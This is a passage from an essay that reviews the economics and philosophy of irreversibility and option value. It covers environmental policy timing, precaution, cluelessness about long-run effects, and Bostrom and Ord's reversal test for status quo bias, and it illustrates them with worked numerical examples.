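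Sometimes people learn only by acting. If the county had to run the farm for a season to find out where the waste went, it would learn nothing by waiting, but building a removable farm would still be worth 30 − c/2. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes a climate study in which the chance to learn could justify higher emissions now, because a larger build-up of greenhouse gases reveals more about their effects. Such an experiment is attractive only if people can withstand its results.

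Finally, a delay may never end, as can happen with a moratorium that nobody is obliged to lift. If waiting becomes permanent with probability q, waiting is worth £20(1 − q) million. When q is above 0.75, that value is below £5 million, and the county would do better to build a farm it could never remove.

### When does learning favour the flexible choice?

Waiting is not always best, even with the irreversibility effect. If the farm's first season were worth £30 million, the county should build at once, because building irreversibly would be worth £25 million and waiting only £20 million. The prospect of learning from the survey raises the value that the first season must exceed to justify building from £5 million to £25 million.

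Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the effect for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount chosen. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher ask how far it extends to other choices, such as how much of a valley to develop. They say the effect holds if better information moves the best first choice closer to the most flexible one, or at least no further away.

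They use a theorem that Larry Epstein published in 1980. The fish farm shows why it works. Let p be the probability that the tides will carry the waste away. A county that has already built can expect 90p − 50 from the later seasons. A county that has waited can have the same amount or zero, whichever is larger. Compared with having waited, having built is therefore worth:

D(p) = min(90p − 50, 0)

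At p = ½, D is −5. The survey will move p to either 0, where D is −50, or 1, where D is 0, for an average of −25. The survey therefore weakens the case for building early by £20 million. This happens because D is concave, rising to zero and then staying flat. When information spreads people's beliefs out, the average of a concave function falls or stays the same.

Epstein's theorem describes how better information affects a choice of amount. Let J(x, p) be the best expected later benefit after a first choice x, given beliefs p. If the slope of J with respect to x is concave in p, better information lowers the best x or leaves it unchanged, and if the slope is convex, it raises the best x or leaves it unchanged. Whether this counts as an irreversibility effect depends on whether a small or large x is more flexible.

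The prospect of learning more can sometimes lead people to keep fewer options open. Suppose someone spreads their wealth over three periods and learns, after the first, what return their savings will earn between the second and the third. Saving more in the first period leaves more options open. But if the person strongly prefers steady consumption, the prospect of learning the return can make them save less. They know the information will help them divide what is left, so they expect to be better off later and spend more now.

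Narain and colleagues ran simulations that separated this preference for steady consumption from dislike of risk. The effect failed only when people were unwilling to trade consumption between periods, whether their risk aversion was high or low. They consider this a special case because analysts usually just add up discounted benefits across years. That is reasonable for a portfolio of public projects, but less so for a family that needs food every year.

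Narain and colleagues accept one other exception, an artificial example in which benefits rise and fall in waves as the amount grows. They reject a third, in which a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Epstein found that learning could lead the firm to buy either more machines or fewer, and concluded that the effect failed. The disagreement was partly about how to measure flexibility. Narain and colleagues reply that if workers can easily replace machines, owning fewer machines gives the firm a wider range of possible output, and if they can't, owning more does. In both cases, learning moves the firm towards the wider range.

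*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a simpler sufficient condition for the effect, which is that information is worth more to people the more flexible their position is. The survey is worth £20 million to a county that has waited and nothing to one that has built a farm it can't remove.

### Sunstein's precautionary principle

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, regulators should buy an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later when they don't know how large or how likely it is. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in.

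Sunstein compares cutting greenhouse gas emissions to buying land containing gold that is too expensive to mine. The investor pays now for the chance to dig later if mining becomes cheaper. A country that cuts emissions pays now so that later generations will have more ways to respond if the damage turns out to be severe. Sunstein calls this "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". Unlike the county, which kept its options open by doing nothing, a country that does nothing about emissions may lose some of its options.

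The principle doesn't set the size of the premium. The county should pay up to £15 million, the difference between £20 million and £5 million, for the right to decide after the survey. If the developer charged £18 million to hold the offer open, the county should license the farm now. Regulators who know neither the size nor the likelihood of a harm can't calculate this limit without rough guesses.

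Sunstein also warns that every option, including regulation, may carry a risk of irreversible harm. In those cases regulators can't simply choose the precautionary side, so they have to compare the harms.

### Sunk costs and lasting damage

Suppose a government makes power stations install scrubbers, which remove pollutants from their exhaust gases. If the pollution proves harmless, the power stations can't get their money back. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, argues that such sunk costs are a reason to wait, while the lasting damage the policy would prevent is a reason to act sooner. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both, so it may recommend a policy too early or too late.

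Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example. A government can spend $2 billion, either now or in ten years, to permanently stop emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton of pollutant in the environment currently does $20 of harm a year. In ten years that figure will become either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and then stay the same. The pollutant decays by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%.

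Adopting the policy now prevents $2.5 billion in damage, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the government could wait ten years and adopt it only if the harm rises to $30. Waiting saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs and adds $1.243 billion in expected damage, so it is better by $87 million. Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Case | Costs saved by waiting ($ billion) | Damage added by waiting ($ billion) | Better choice |
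|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant decays by 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Government can recover 90% of the cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |
| Harm will become $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

Making the policy easier to undo is enough to justify adopting it now, but only if the government can recover a large share of the cost. If it could recover less than 62.5%, the right to cancel would be worthless, because the government would keep the policy even after learning that the harm was only $10.

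In the last case the average harm is still $20, but waiting is better by $506 million. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the harm turns out to be high, the government will want the policy anyway, so it will regret having paid early only if the harm turns out to be low. The county, by contrast, would regret building only if the news was bad.

### How much harm should trigger a policy?

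In the 1998 model, a government can act at any time, and information never stops arriving. The stock of pollutant, M, changes according to:

dM/dt = βE − δM

E is yearly emissions, β is the share that the environment absorbs, and δ is the rate at which the pollutant decays. The stock does θM of harm each year, where θ is the harm per ton. θ grows at an average rate α but also moves at random, with volatility σ. The government should adopt the policy once θ reaches:

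θ* = [γ / (γ − 1)] × k(r − α)(r + δ − α) / β

Here k is the cost of permanently removing one ton of yearly emissions, and r is the discount rate. Everything after the multiplication sign is the ordinary cost-benefit threshold, at which the damage prevented just covers the cost. The fraction in square brackets is the extra margin for uncertainty. It depends on:

γ = ½ − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

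γ is always greater than 1, and it falls as σ rises, so more uncertainty means a higher threshold.

Pindyck uses the same cost, emissions and decay rate as in the simple example, and assumes that harm has no upward trend and a volatility of 20% a year. With γ equal to 2, the threshold for adopting the policy doubles from the ordinary $16 a ton to $32. At the current harm of $20, adopting the policy would produce a net gain of $0.5 billion, but the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion. The government should therefore wait until the policy's benefits are twice its costs.

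The threshold is about $60 if volatility is 40%, and about $158 if it is 80%. With 20% volatility and a discount rate of 2%, the threshold is only about $14, so the government should act immediately. Slower decay also favours action, but even if the pollutant never decayed, the formula would give a threshold of about $21 at the original discount rate, still just above the current harm.

Waiting does so well partly because Pindyck sets up the choice so that adopting the policy commits the government to a permanent cut at a large sunk cost, while a short delay adds only a short period of emissions. In another version, the government can cut emissions gradually. If harm is certain to grow by 1% a year, the government immediately cuts emissions from 300,000 tons to about 70,000, and later to zero. More uncertainty makes the first cut smaller.

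### Which irreversibility matters more?

Irreversibility affects a decision today only if it might stop people from doing what they will later want to do. Several climate studies that Pindyck reviewed in 2006 concluded that this constraint was a bigger problem for investment than for emissions. Fisher and Narain (2003) found that uncertainty justified smaller initial emissions cuts, because sunk investment mattered much more than the long life of greenhouse gases. Charles Kolstad reached a similar result in a model where temperatures changed slowly enough for later generations to correct course by emitting a little less.

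Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, criticize Pindyck's models because lasting damage creates no option value in them. In their own model, the economy can't have negative emissions, so it can't quickly remove pollution that turns out to be more harmful than expected. It can pay for a large clean-up only once. If the clean-up is cheap, the economy can pollute more now because it can fix the problem later, but it should pollute less if the clean-up is expensive.

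Pommeret and Prieur took the cost from DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, which put it at $27.28 per ton of carbon dioxide. At this cost, ignoring both kinds of irreversibility would lead to too much pollution, contrary to the earlier studies. The two effects cancel out at a cost of about $10. But Pommeret and Prieur set the uncertainty as high as their equations allowed, and they say that permitting more than one clean-up would probably weaken the result.

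A possible catastrophe can also reverse the case for waiting, depending on what would cause it. Pindyck describes a model by Harry Clarke and William Reed in which a catastrophe permanently reduces welfare to zero. In the model, people should pollute more now if the probability of catastrophe doesn't depend on pollution, since they may lose the future anyway, but less if that probability rises steeply with pollution. Pindyck knew of no simple rule for adapting environmental policy to uncertainty.

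### When later officials ignore the evidence

The fish farm calculation assumes that whoever decides next year will read the survey. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) examines what happens when new officials ignore what their predecessors learned. In the model, pollution builds up and may trigger a catastrophe after it passes a tipping point. Nobody knows whether the tipping point is still ahead or the danger was there from the start.

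Each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the tipping point is still ahead. Suppose people start with a 50% belief that the danger is already present, and that if it is, its hazard rate is 5% a year. After twenty safe years, they should lower that belief to about 27%. But in the model, each new official takes office with the same belief as the last, regardless of how many safe years have passed.

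Officials who are too pessimistic may pollute too much. If they think they have already passed the tipping point, they have little reason to hold back, because in this model pollution beyond that point doesn't increase the danger further. Guillouet and Martimort prove that a brief cap on pollution at the very start can help when the later of the two possible tipping points is either close enough or far enough away. This holds even though a cap is cruder than the policy an ideal planner would choose.

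If officials are instead too confident that the tipping point lies ahead, they may be too cautious, and a minimum level of activity could be better than a cap. Guillouet and Martimort call this a "reverse Precautionary Principle". A legislature would therefore need to know which mistake its officials are likely to make before limiting their choices. Guillouet and Martimort expect independent agencies with long horizons to need blunt caps less, because such agencies are more likely to remember what earlier officials learned.

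## Does reversibility help someone who cannot foresee the long run?

The county with the fish farm knew what might go wrong and when a survey would show whether it had. Someone who is clueless about the long run doesn't know which distant harms to look for and has no scheduled survey to reveal them. The 2026 essay on reversibility recommends the reversibility rule to such people anyway, because some of their projects will probably turn out badly.

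### Restoring the things an act touched

Since nobody can undo all of an act's consequences, the essay also defines reversibility more narrowly. An act is partially reversible to the extent that people can easily return its "particulars", the people and objects directly involved, to something near their original circumstances. For example, someone who knocks a glass off a table can sweep up and put out another glass without accounting for every drink the broken one would have held.

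People can estimate by experiment what it would cost to undo an action. For example, a town that puts up a statue can find out what it would cost to melt it down.

The essay then suggests that the two kinds of reversibility may go together, so that when an act's particulars are easy to restore, people are also more likely to be able to undo its wider consequences. It argues this mainly on the grounds that some indirect effects depend on direct ones. If a charity hands out bed nets against malaria, the lives it saves may make the population grow. If the charity stops, it saves no more lives, and that source of growth may stop too.

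But the children it has already saved will go on living and may have children of their own. The essay's gossip example is an even bigger problem for the suggestion. Jane falsely tells Jesse that Jack is about to quit his job, and Jesse tells five other people. Jane can correct Jesse in one conversation, but the other five will still believe the story.

Nobody can check how strong the connection is, because that would require following the effects of a sample of acts for centuries. We can reasonably expect that ending a cause will end the effects that need it to continue. But many of the effects that worry people who cannot foresee the long run continue without their cause once they have started.

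### Subtracting the cost of reversal

The essay proposes scoring each action as follows:

EV(α) − λR(α)

Here α is the action, EV(α) is its expected value, R(α) is how hard it is to reverse, and λ sets how much that difficulty matters. In the essay, the score is meant for choosing between actions that already look good, since being easy to undo doesn't make an action good.

Suppose a charity can fight malaria in a village by handing out nets or by draining a marsh where mosquitoes breed. Ending the net programme would reduce the total benefit by 5 units, and refilling the marsh would reduce it by 60.

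| | EV | R | Score if λ = 0.1 | Score if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 90 | 5 | 89.5 | 87.5 |
| Draining | 100 | 60 | 94 | 70 |

Draining wins if λ is below about 0.18, and nets win if it is above. The essay doesn't explain how to choose λ, so the charity can get either answer.

One way to interpret λ is as the probability that someone will reverse the action. Subtracting λR then accounts for the expected cost of reversal if EV leaves it out, but counts that cost twice if EV already includes it, as a full calculation would.

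This probability also differs between actions. Removing a brick clinic might cost as much as refilling the marsh, but few people will ever want to remove a clinic. With a single λ, the formula deducts the same amount from both.

The formula also has trouble with actions that nobody can reverse. If R is infinite, any λ above zero gives a score of minus infinity, however small the possible harm. The essay's formula puts no limit on how much irreversibility can matter. In the fish farm example, the damage set that limit, because the county would leave the farm in place if removing it cost more than the damage.

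Another difficulty is that the essay allows R to include moral costs. It describes a malaria charity keeping infected mosquitoes in case ending malaria turns out to be a mistake, though it explicitly doesn't recommend this. Releasing them would be monstrous because ending malaria does so much good. If that counts towards R, an action gets a lower score under the formula because it does good.

On a more charitable reading, λR could stand in for the harms people can't foresee, since the essay lets them calculate EV from only the effects they can assess. The formula then counts nothing twice. But λ has to reflect how likely unforeseen harm is and how likely someone is to correct it, and a clueless person has little basis for estimating either probability.

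### Who will correct the mistake?

A reversible act does less harm than an irreversible one only if later people notice the harm, trace it to the act, and are able and willing to undo it. Suppose a town repaints its playground and children who play there develop a rash within a week. If the chances of meeting these four conditions, each given the ones before, are 90%, 90%, 95% and 95%, the town has a 73% chance of correcting its mistake. For a harm that appears after fifty years, the chances might be 80%, 20%, 70% and 60%, which give about a 7% chance of correction.

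Suppose a council closes a road and, as a result, a tyrant is born three centuries later. There is practically no chance that anyone could correct this harm by reversing the closure. People would notice the tyrant, but nobody could trace the birth to the road, and reopening it would not help.

Later people may also undo things that were doing good. Suppose an act is equally likely to turn out 100 units good or 100 units bad. Let c be the chance that later people undo it if it is bad, and f the chance that they undo it if it is good. If undoing it costs nothing and brings its value back to zero, being reversible is worth:

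½ × 100c − ½ × 100f = 50(c − f)

Reversibility helps someone who cannot foresee the long run only if later people undo bad acts more often than good ones. If they undo 7% of bad acts and 2% of good ones, reversibility is worth 2.5 units. If they instead undo 10% of the good ones, it is worth −1.5 units.

The essay counts disease eradication as highly reversible because the United States declared measles eliminated in 2000 and has since had outbreaks. The example also shows the danger of reversibility, since the return of measles was harmful and didn't correct a mistake. Eckerström Liedholm describes the same tension in work on wild animals, where people want good effects to last but also want to be able to undo harmful ones. Making effects easy to reverse helps with the second aim but can get in the way of the first.

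The essay admits that its proposal relies on future people being well-meaning. It also suggests that giving them more control may be good in itself, citing Amartya Sen's view that well-being consists in what people can actually do and be. Sen's view gives a reason to leave people choices even if they use them badly, but that reason no longer concerns which act has the better consequences.

Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, lists similar assumptions behind a larger version of the idea, which is that we should prevent human extinction so that our descendants can decide whether humanity's survival is good. The argument assumes that our descendants would be more confident about this than we are, and that they would be right. It also assumes that the good we did if they found survival to be good would outweigh the harm if they found it to be bad, which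 depends partly on whether they could still make up for our mistake. Buhler thinks these assumptions all require judgement calls that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines.

### DiGiovanni's challenge

The essay does not engage closely with DiGiovanni's argument, which could undermine the reversibility rule along with everything else. DiGiovanni (2026) sets out the argument in three premises in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*.

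1. To justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, we need to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting that value to be higher, lower or equal.
3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

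So we are never justified in preferring one action to another on these grounds. We may still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

The essay's reply is that reversibility bears on consequences, because bad effects that people can reverse may not last. But DiGiovanni's first premise concerns the balance of all the consequences, and the essay gives only one consideration on one side. Reversing an act also has long-run effects that nobody can foresee. DiGiovanni also rejects leaving hard questions to the future, arguing that we can't control our influence on the future precisely enough or compare the coarse outcomes we can imagine.

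The marsh example shows that a small advantage achieves little under this kind of ignorance. Suppose that reasonable estimates of the long-run value of nets and of draining both run from −500 to +500, and that being easier to undo adds 30 to every estimate for nets. The range for nets is then −470 to +530. Under the maximality rule, which many writers on cluelessness use, we should prefer nets only if they do better on every reasonable set of estimates. If nets are worth −470 and draining +500 on one such set, the rule gives no verdict, just as before we added the 30.

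Some people think this rule demands too much. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) describes a prize-winning essay from the cluelessness competition in which Magnus Vinding proposes degrees of preference. Vinding's example of a measure divides the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For nets and draining, that is 30 / (500 + 500) = 0.03, a very slight preference for nets. Vinding suggests that research and building up flexible resources might do well on such a measure. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that it would guide action in practice, because the edges of the ranges are hopelessly vague.

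Another objection comes from the post *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, which asks why impartial altruism should be special when learning seems to work in much the same way in many fields. If it isn't special, we might have more reason to follow some strategy for learning than to do nothing. DiGiovanni replies to arguments of this kind that we can trust our judgement where we understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases. We have neither advantage with the impartial good, and people trying to promote it have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions.

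This seems right about effects centuries away, where nobody has ever received feedback. It is less convincing about whether people tend to repair damage they can see, since history provides plenty of evidence on that. But that evidence supports reversibility only as protection against visible damage. DiGiovanni leaves an opening for people who accept the first two premises but think some cautious step, such as saving resources until we know more, is justified without arbitrary judgements. They should take that step, but they would have to show that its justification doesn't rely on such judgements.

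### Setting aside what nobody can assess

A rival proposal is to decide on the basis of the effects we can assess and give the rest no weight. Its supporters call this bracketing. Clifton (2025), in *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness*, explains the idea by comparing donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The case for each donation has two parts:

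W(donation) = W(direct effects) + W(indirect effects)

The direct effects favour the malaria charity. The indirect effects are much less clear, since saving a child's life might raise or lower population growth, and faster growth might be good or bad. Clifton suggests counting the indirect effects as zero, because it seems silly to let reasons we can't weigh override reasons we can.

This differs from claiming that the indirect effects cancel out. If they cancelled out exactly, one new reason in favour of the malaria charity would tip the balance. Clifton thinks we should probably sometimes still give the reasons a combined weight of zero after adding the new one. Clifton is not fully convinced by the proposal, and accepts that the line between reasons we can and can't weigh up is blurred.

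Aldred and Tremlett describe two versions of bracketing. Suppose a woman named Ann would clearly lose her fishing if the charity drained the marsh. Nobody can tell whether any other individual villager would be helped or harmed, but the village as a whole would clearly gain. In bottom-up bracketing, the charity considers people one at a time and counts only those for whom the effect is clear, so it leaves the marsh alone because of Ann's loss. In top-down bracketing, the charity looks for the largest group for which the overall effect is clear, which is the whole village, so it drains the marsh.

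DiGiovanni objects that the way we group the effects we can weigh seems arbitrary. As a judge in the competition, he also doubted that even the best version would guide action. Donating to the malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so we would reach clear verdicts both for and against donating, with no way to balance them.

The reversibility essay mentions bracketing as one way to calculate EV, but bracketing doesn't fit easily with subtracting λR. Bracketing gives unforeseeable effects a weight of zero, and subtracting λR as protection against them brings them back in. Someone who brackets can still care about reversibility for ordinary reasons. If there is a 20% chance that the villagers will want their marsh back within ten years, the calculation should include the cost of refilling it, like any other effect that can be assessed.

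### Which way out of paralysis?

In January 2026, a commenter called 12345 argued for keeping options open in the discussion below Buhler's post. Extinction, the commenter argued, removes every option, including correcting our mistakes, while survival keeps our ability to solve problems, and we can see this without estimating the welfare of the whole future. The commenter added that civilisation might collapse if cluelessness paralysed everyone, so something has to break the paralysis, and preserving options seemed a principled way to do it.

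Buhler answered that the argument does rely on a claim about welfare. For someone who cares impartially about all sentient beings, more options are good only if people will eventually use them in ways that make things better overall. People could value humanity's survival for its own sake, but they would have to defend that value separately.

Buhler tentatively preferred bracketing, because we can see that reducing the agony of animals near us is good for those animals, whatever follows later. Buhler would choose to preserve options if the assumptions behind the argument for doing so were convincing, but anyone convinced by them would no longer be clueless, and so would have no paralysis to escape.

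That last point also applies to the reversibility rule. To prefer reversible acts because of their long-run consequences, we need grounds for thinking that later people will undo more harm than good. Having such grounds means already knowing something about the long run, and the fact that an act is reversible can't provide them. Bracketing avoids this problem because it requires no claim about how the long run will go, but its supporters still have to explain why we may leave out effects that they agree could matter enormously.

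### Rules for people who can't calculate

Thorstad and Mogensen defend simple rules without claiming to foresee the long run. They distinguish substantive rationality, which concerns what a person chooses, from procedural rationality, which concerns how they choose it. A rule that simplifies or ignores long-run effects can be a rational way to decide even if nobody can show that it picks the option with the best long-run results.

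Part of their case is that deciding would take too long. Someone who tried to model how getting up early would affect the future of civilisation would need years to do it. The answer would also depend on differences in probability far too small for anyone to judge. If getting up early had a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe, that would presumably be reason enough to do it, unless sleeping in had a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing a similar one.

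Preferring what is easy to undo could be a good rule in this sense. A tenant who can't decide on a paint colour or a floor tile can try a paint first, since repainting is cheap, and doesn't need a view about the year 2500 to do so. The tenant also knows from experience that people often change their minds about colours.

DiGiovanni replies to Thorstad and Mogensen that an action isn't shown to be impartially better just because a rule favours it. We would also need a reason to believe that the rule tracks the expected consequences. This is a fair objection to anyone who uses the reversibility rule to show that one charity does more good than another over all of time. The objection doesn't apply to the tenant, who only wants to avoid living with an ugly floor.

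The charity's choice about the marsh is harder to settle with a simple rule. Thorstad and Mogensen think that large projects meant to shape the long-run future should be difficult to decide on, and that some paralysis may be appropriate. A charity with a year to plan has time to ask who fishes in the marsh, how long refilling it would take and who would pay.

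## Does the rule quietly favour the status quo?

If the charity spends a year asking about the marsh, the marsh stays where it is, and it stays another year if the answers are unclear and the charity waits again. People who follow the reversibility rule will often leave things alone, even though the rule doesn't mention the status quo. The rule also gives anyone who already dislikes a change a respectable reason to oppose it.

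Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it is the status quo. Experiments suggest that people often prefer the status quo, but it is harder to show that this preference is unjustified.

### Mugs, investments and power cuts

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which students filled in a short questionnaire and received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate. They could then swap by raising a card marked "Trade". About 90% kept what they had. The researchers had handed out the gifts at random, so about half the students should have received the one they liked less.

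Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may not have made a mistake. People may become fond of a mug as soon as it is theirs, which gives them a good reason to keep it.

Good manners may also explain the result. In *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect*, Baratgin, Godin and Jamet (2022) ran a similar experiment with a pen and a small box of sweets in New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific whose indigenous people are the Kanak. When a French experimenter spoke French, 50 of 60 French participants and 49 of 60 Kanak participants kept their item. When a Kanak experimenter spoke a Kanak language, only 30 of 60 Kanak participants did. Baratgin and colleagues think that people in the French setting saw the item as a present, which it would be rude to trade away, while in Kanak custom a gift begins an exchange.

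Practice also affects people's willingness to trade. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* (2010), people no longer showed any reluctance after the experimenters had made them give away their items in a series of exchanges.

In an experiment that didn't involve gifts, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988, *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*) asked people to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing between a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some people read that much of the money was already in one of these, and that the taxes and brokers' fees for moving it would be insignificant. People chose an investment more often when the question described it as the one they already held.

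Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the 1988 questions with 311 Americans and then 316 more. The effect was strongest in a question about dividing a budget between safer cars and safer roads. The odds of choosing a given split were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the current one as when it was an alternative. The effect also appeared for investments and for job offers from colleges, though for two of the four investments the difference was too small to rule out chance. Xiao and colleagues found little or no effect in a question about the colour of a new car, where the original study had found a clear one.

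They suggest that the car question differs because the buyer only has to tell the dealer to change the colour, and the result is sure. Someone who imagines changing jobs may think of moving house and making new friends, even if the question doesn't mention them. Some of what looks like bias may therefore be a sensible response to difficulties that people read into the question.

Surveys of real customers also found large differences. Researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some had much more reliable power than others.

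| Customers' current service | Chose their own service | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Low reliability | 58.3% | 5.8% |

These customers were not randomly assigned to their service, and some may have adapted to it, for example by buying a generator. Car insurance gave a similar result. When drivers in Pennsylvania could pay less by giving up part of their right to sue, 75% kept the full right. When drivers in New Jersey could pay more to gain the full right, only 20% did.

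Bostrom and Ord admit that no single result proves people are irrational. But people favoured the status quo even where changing would have been easy and they could probably have changed back, so fear of irreversible change can't be the whole explanation. Someone who says they oppose a change because it is hard to undo may have disliked it before thinking about how to undo it.

### The reversal test

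Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to detect status quo bias in arguments about whether a change would have good consequences. Their main example is a medically safe and affordable way to make people more intelligent. Many people think the results would be bad overall, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Their reversal test is to ask these people whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent.

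1. Someone thinks that a proposed change to some parameter, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask them about changing the same parameter in the opposite direction.
3. If they think this would also be bad overall, they have to explain why no change to the parameter could improve our position.
4. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they suffer from status quo bias.

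The test relies on the idea of a local optimum, a value from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. On a graph of how good the consequences are at each level of intelligence, a small increase would help where the line slopes upwards, and a small decrease would help where it slopes downwards. Both changes would do harm only at a peak. If a parameter can take many values and few of them are peaks, it would be surprising if the present value were one.

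The argument is weaker for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to include a peak than a narrow one. It is also weaker when people have already adjusted the parameter to suit themselves. If a café has tried many prices for tea and settled on the one that earns most, it isn't a coincidence that raising and lowering the price would both lose money.

People can also pass the test by accepting the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents choosing their children's genes, and seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children. Bostrom and Ord say this view may pass. They are less satisfied with a 2004 report in which the US President's Council on Bioethics raised doubts about much longer lives but did not want shorter ones. The council denied that the present lifespan was ideal, but did not explain why both changes would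 be bad.

### Four defences of the status quo

Bostrom and Ord consider four possible justifications for rejecting a change in either direction, and argue that none of them holds for safe improvements in intelligence.

Evolution may already have brought a human trait to its best value. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, because a worse ratio would have made people less likely to survive. But a taste for sugar that helped people when food was scarce is harmful where chocolate bars are everywhere. Larger brains once had drawbacks that plentiful food and modern obstetrics have reduced. A better design may also never have evolved, and evolution favours traits that help people reproduce, whether or not they make people happy.

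One defence of favouring the status quo is that a better state may not be worth the transition costs. The United States might be better off with the metric system and still be right not to switch. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. People can use this defence without claiming that the present state is best. Bostrom and Ord reply that schools would have to adapt to cleverer children only once, while the benefits would be permanent.

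People may think a change would probably help but risks great harm. Bostrom and Ord answer that unexpected results can also be good. If a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, had been deciding whether to become as intelligent as we are, it could hardly have foreseen music or medicine. Greater intelligence might also help people deal with other dangers, such as pandemics.

On person-affecting moral views, we should benefit people who already exist or will exist whatever we do, but we have no general reason to create people with better lives. Bostrom and Ord reply that existing people would benefit from a cleverer younger generation that could find more cures for disease. Most of us would also think it foolish to lower our own intelligence by eating lead paint, so we need a reason to think that raising it a little would not be good for us.

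Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test needs modifying, that people can meet its burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord missed, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they thought. One difficulty for the test is that people may agree that a higher value of something would be better and still oppose trying to reach it, because the attempt could backfire.

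Suppose a village wants clearer water in its pond. A treatment has a 60% chance of clearing the water, which would be worth 10 units, and a 40% chance of causing an algal bloom that does 20 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the villagers reject it. They don't want muddier water either, which means they reject change in both directions even though they don't believe the pond is at its best. But if they could remove the algae for 5 units before it did any harm, the treatment would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, and they should try it. The risk of backfiring is a much better reason to leave things alone when people can't undo the damage.

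### Which defence is an appeal to reversibility?

An appeal to reversibility differs from the defence from transition costs, though they look alike at first, because the cost of making a change can be very different from the cost of reversing it. For the tailor's white cloth, the transition cost is low and the reversal cost is high. People also bear the transition cost whenever they make the change, but bear the reversal cost only if they go back.

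The appeal is therefore mainly a form of the defence from risk. The worry is that if the change goes badly, people will be unable to end the harm or will have to pay a lot to do so. This worry doesn't depend on evolution, and it doesn't depend on person-affecting ethics either, since every option changes which people will exist.

Bostrom and Ord say that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains. That condition is too strict when people can learn more before they decide. The county did better to wait for its survey than to build a fish farm it couldn't remove, even though building at once had a positive expected value. So refusing the farm this year would not have been a sign of bias.

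But option value is a reason to wait only until the survey arrives. If the county still refuses after a favourable report, it needs a different reason, and so does any opponent who would reject the change whatever anyone discovered.

### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord begin their second test by imagining that a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it or find other water. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. It seems clear that people should use it.

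Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will recover and they will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. It seems absurd to put poison in the water to stop this. But if they don't, they will end up as intelligent as if they had used the therapy without any poisoning. The double reversal test is the general form of this argument.

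1. Someone thinks that increasing a parameter and decreasing it would both be bad overall.
2. Imagine that a natural factor is about to move the parameter one way. Would it be good to intervene to cancel out the movement and keep the status quo?
3. If so, imagine a later time when the natural factor is about to vanish. Would it be good to intervene again to undo the first intervention?
4. If not, there is a strong initial case for making the first intervention even when no natural factor threatens.

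The test separates two meanings of "status quo": the present value of the parameter and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. In the story, people first act to keep intelligence at its present level, and later let it rise by leaving things alone. Bostrom and Ord argue that the final judgement already takes all four defences into account, because people who refuse to add poison have considered the drawbacks and risks of being more intelligent.

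The therapy in this story is permanent, so anyone who would use it against the poison accepts that a permanent change can be worth making. They might still object to using it in an unpoisoned world because they could wait and learn more first. In the story, the equivalent would be to keep poisoning the water for another year while scientists studied whether higher intelligence was good for society. Few people would support that, which suggests that the chance to learn more isn't the objectors' real reason for opposing the therapy.

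The two cases aren't quite the same, though. Adding poison injures people, and someone might refuse to do that without believing that higher intelligence is better. Bostrom and Ord set such moral differences aside because they ask only about consequences. An opponent might also doubt that the therapy is safe, which is a premise of the story.

### What else closes options?

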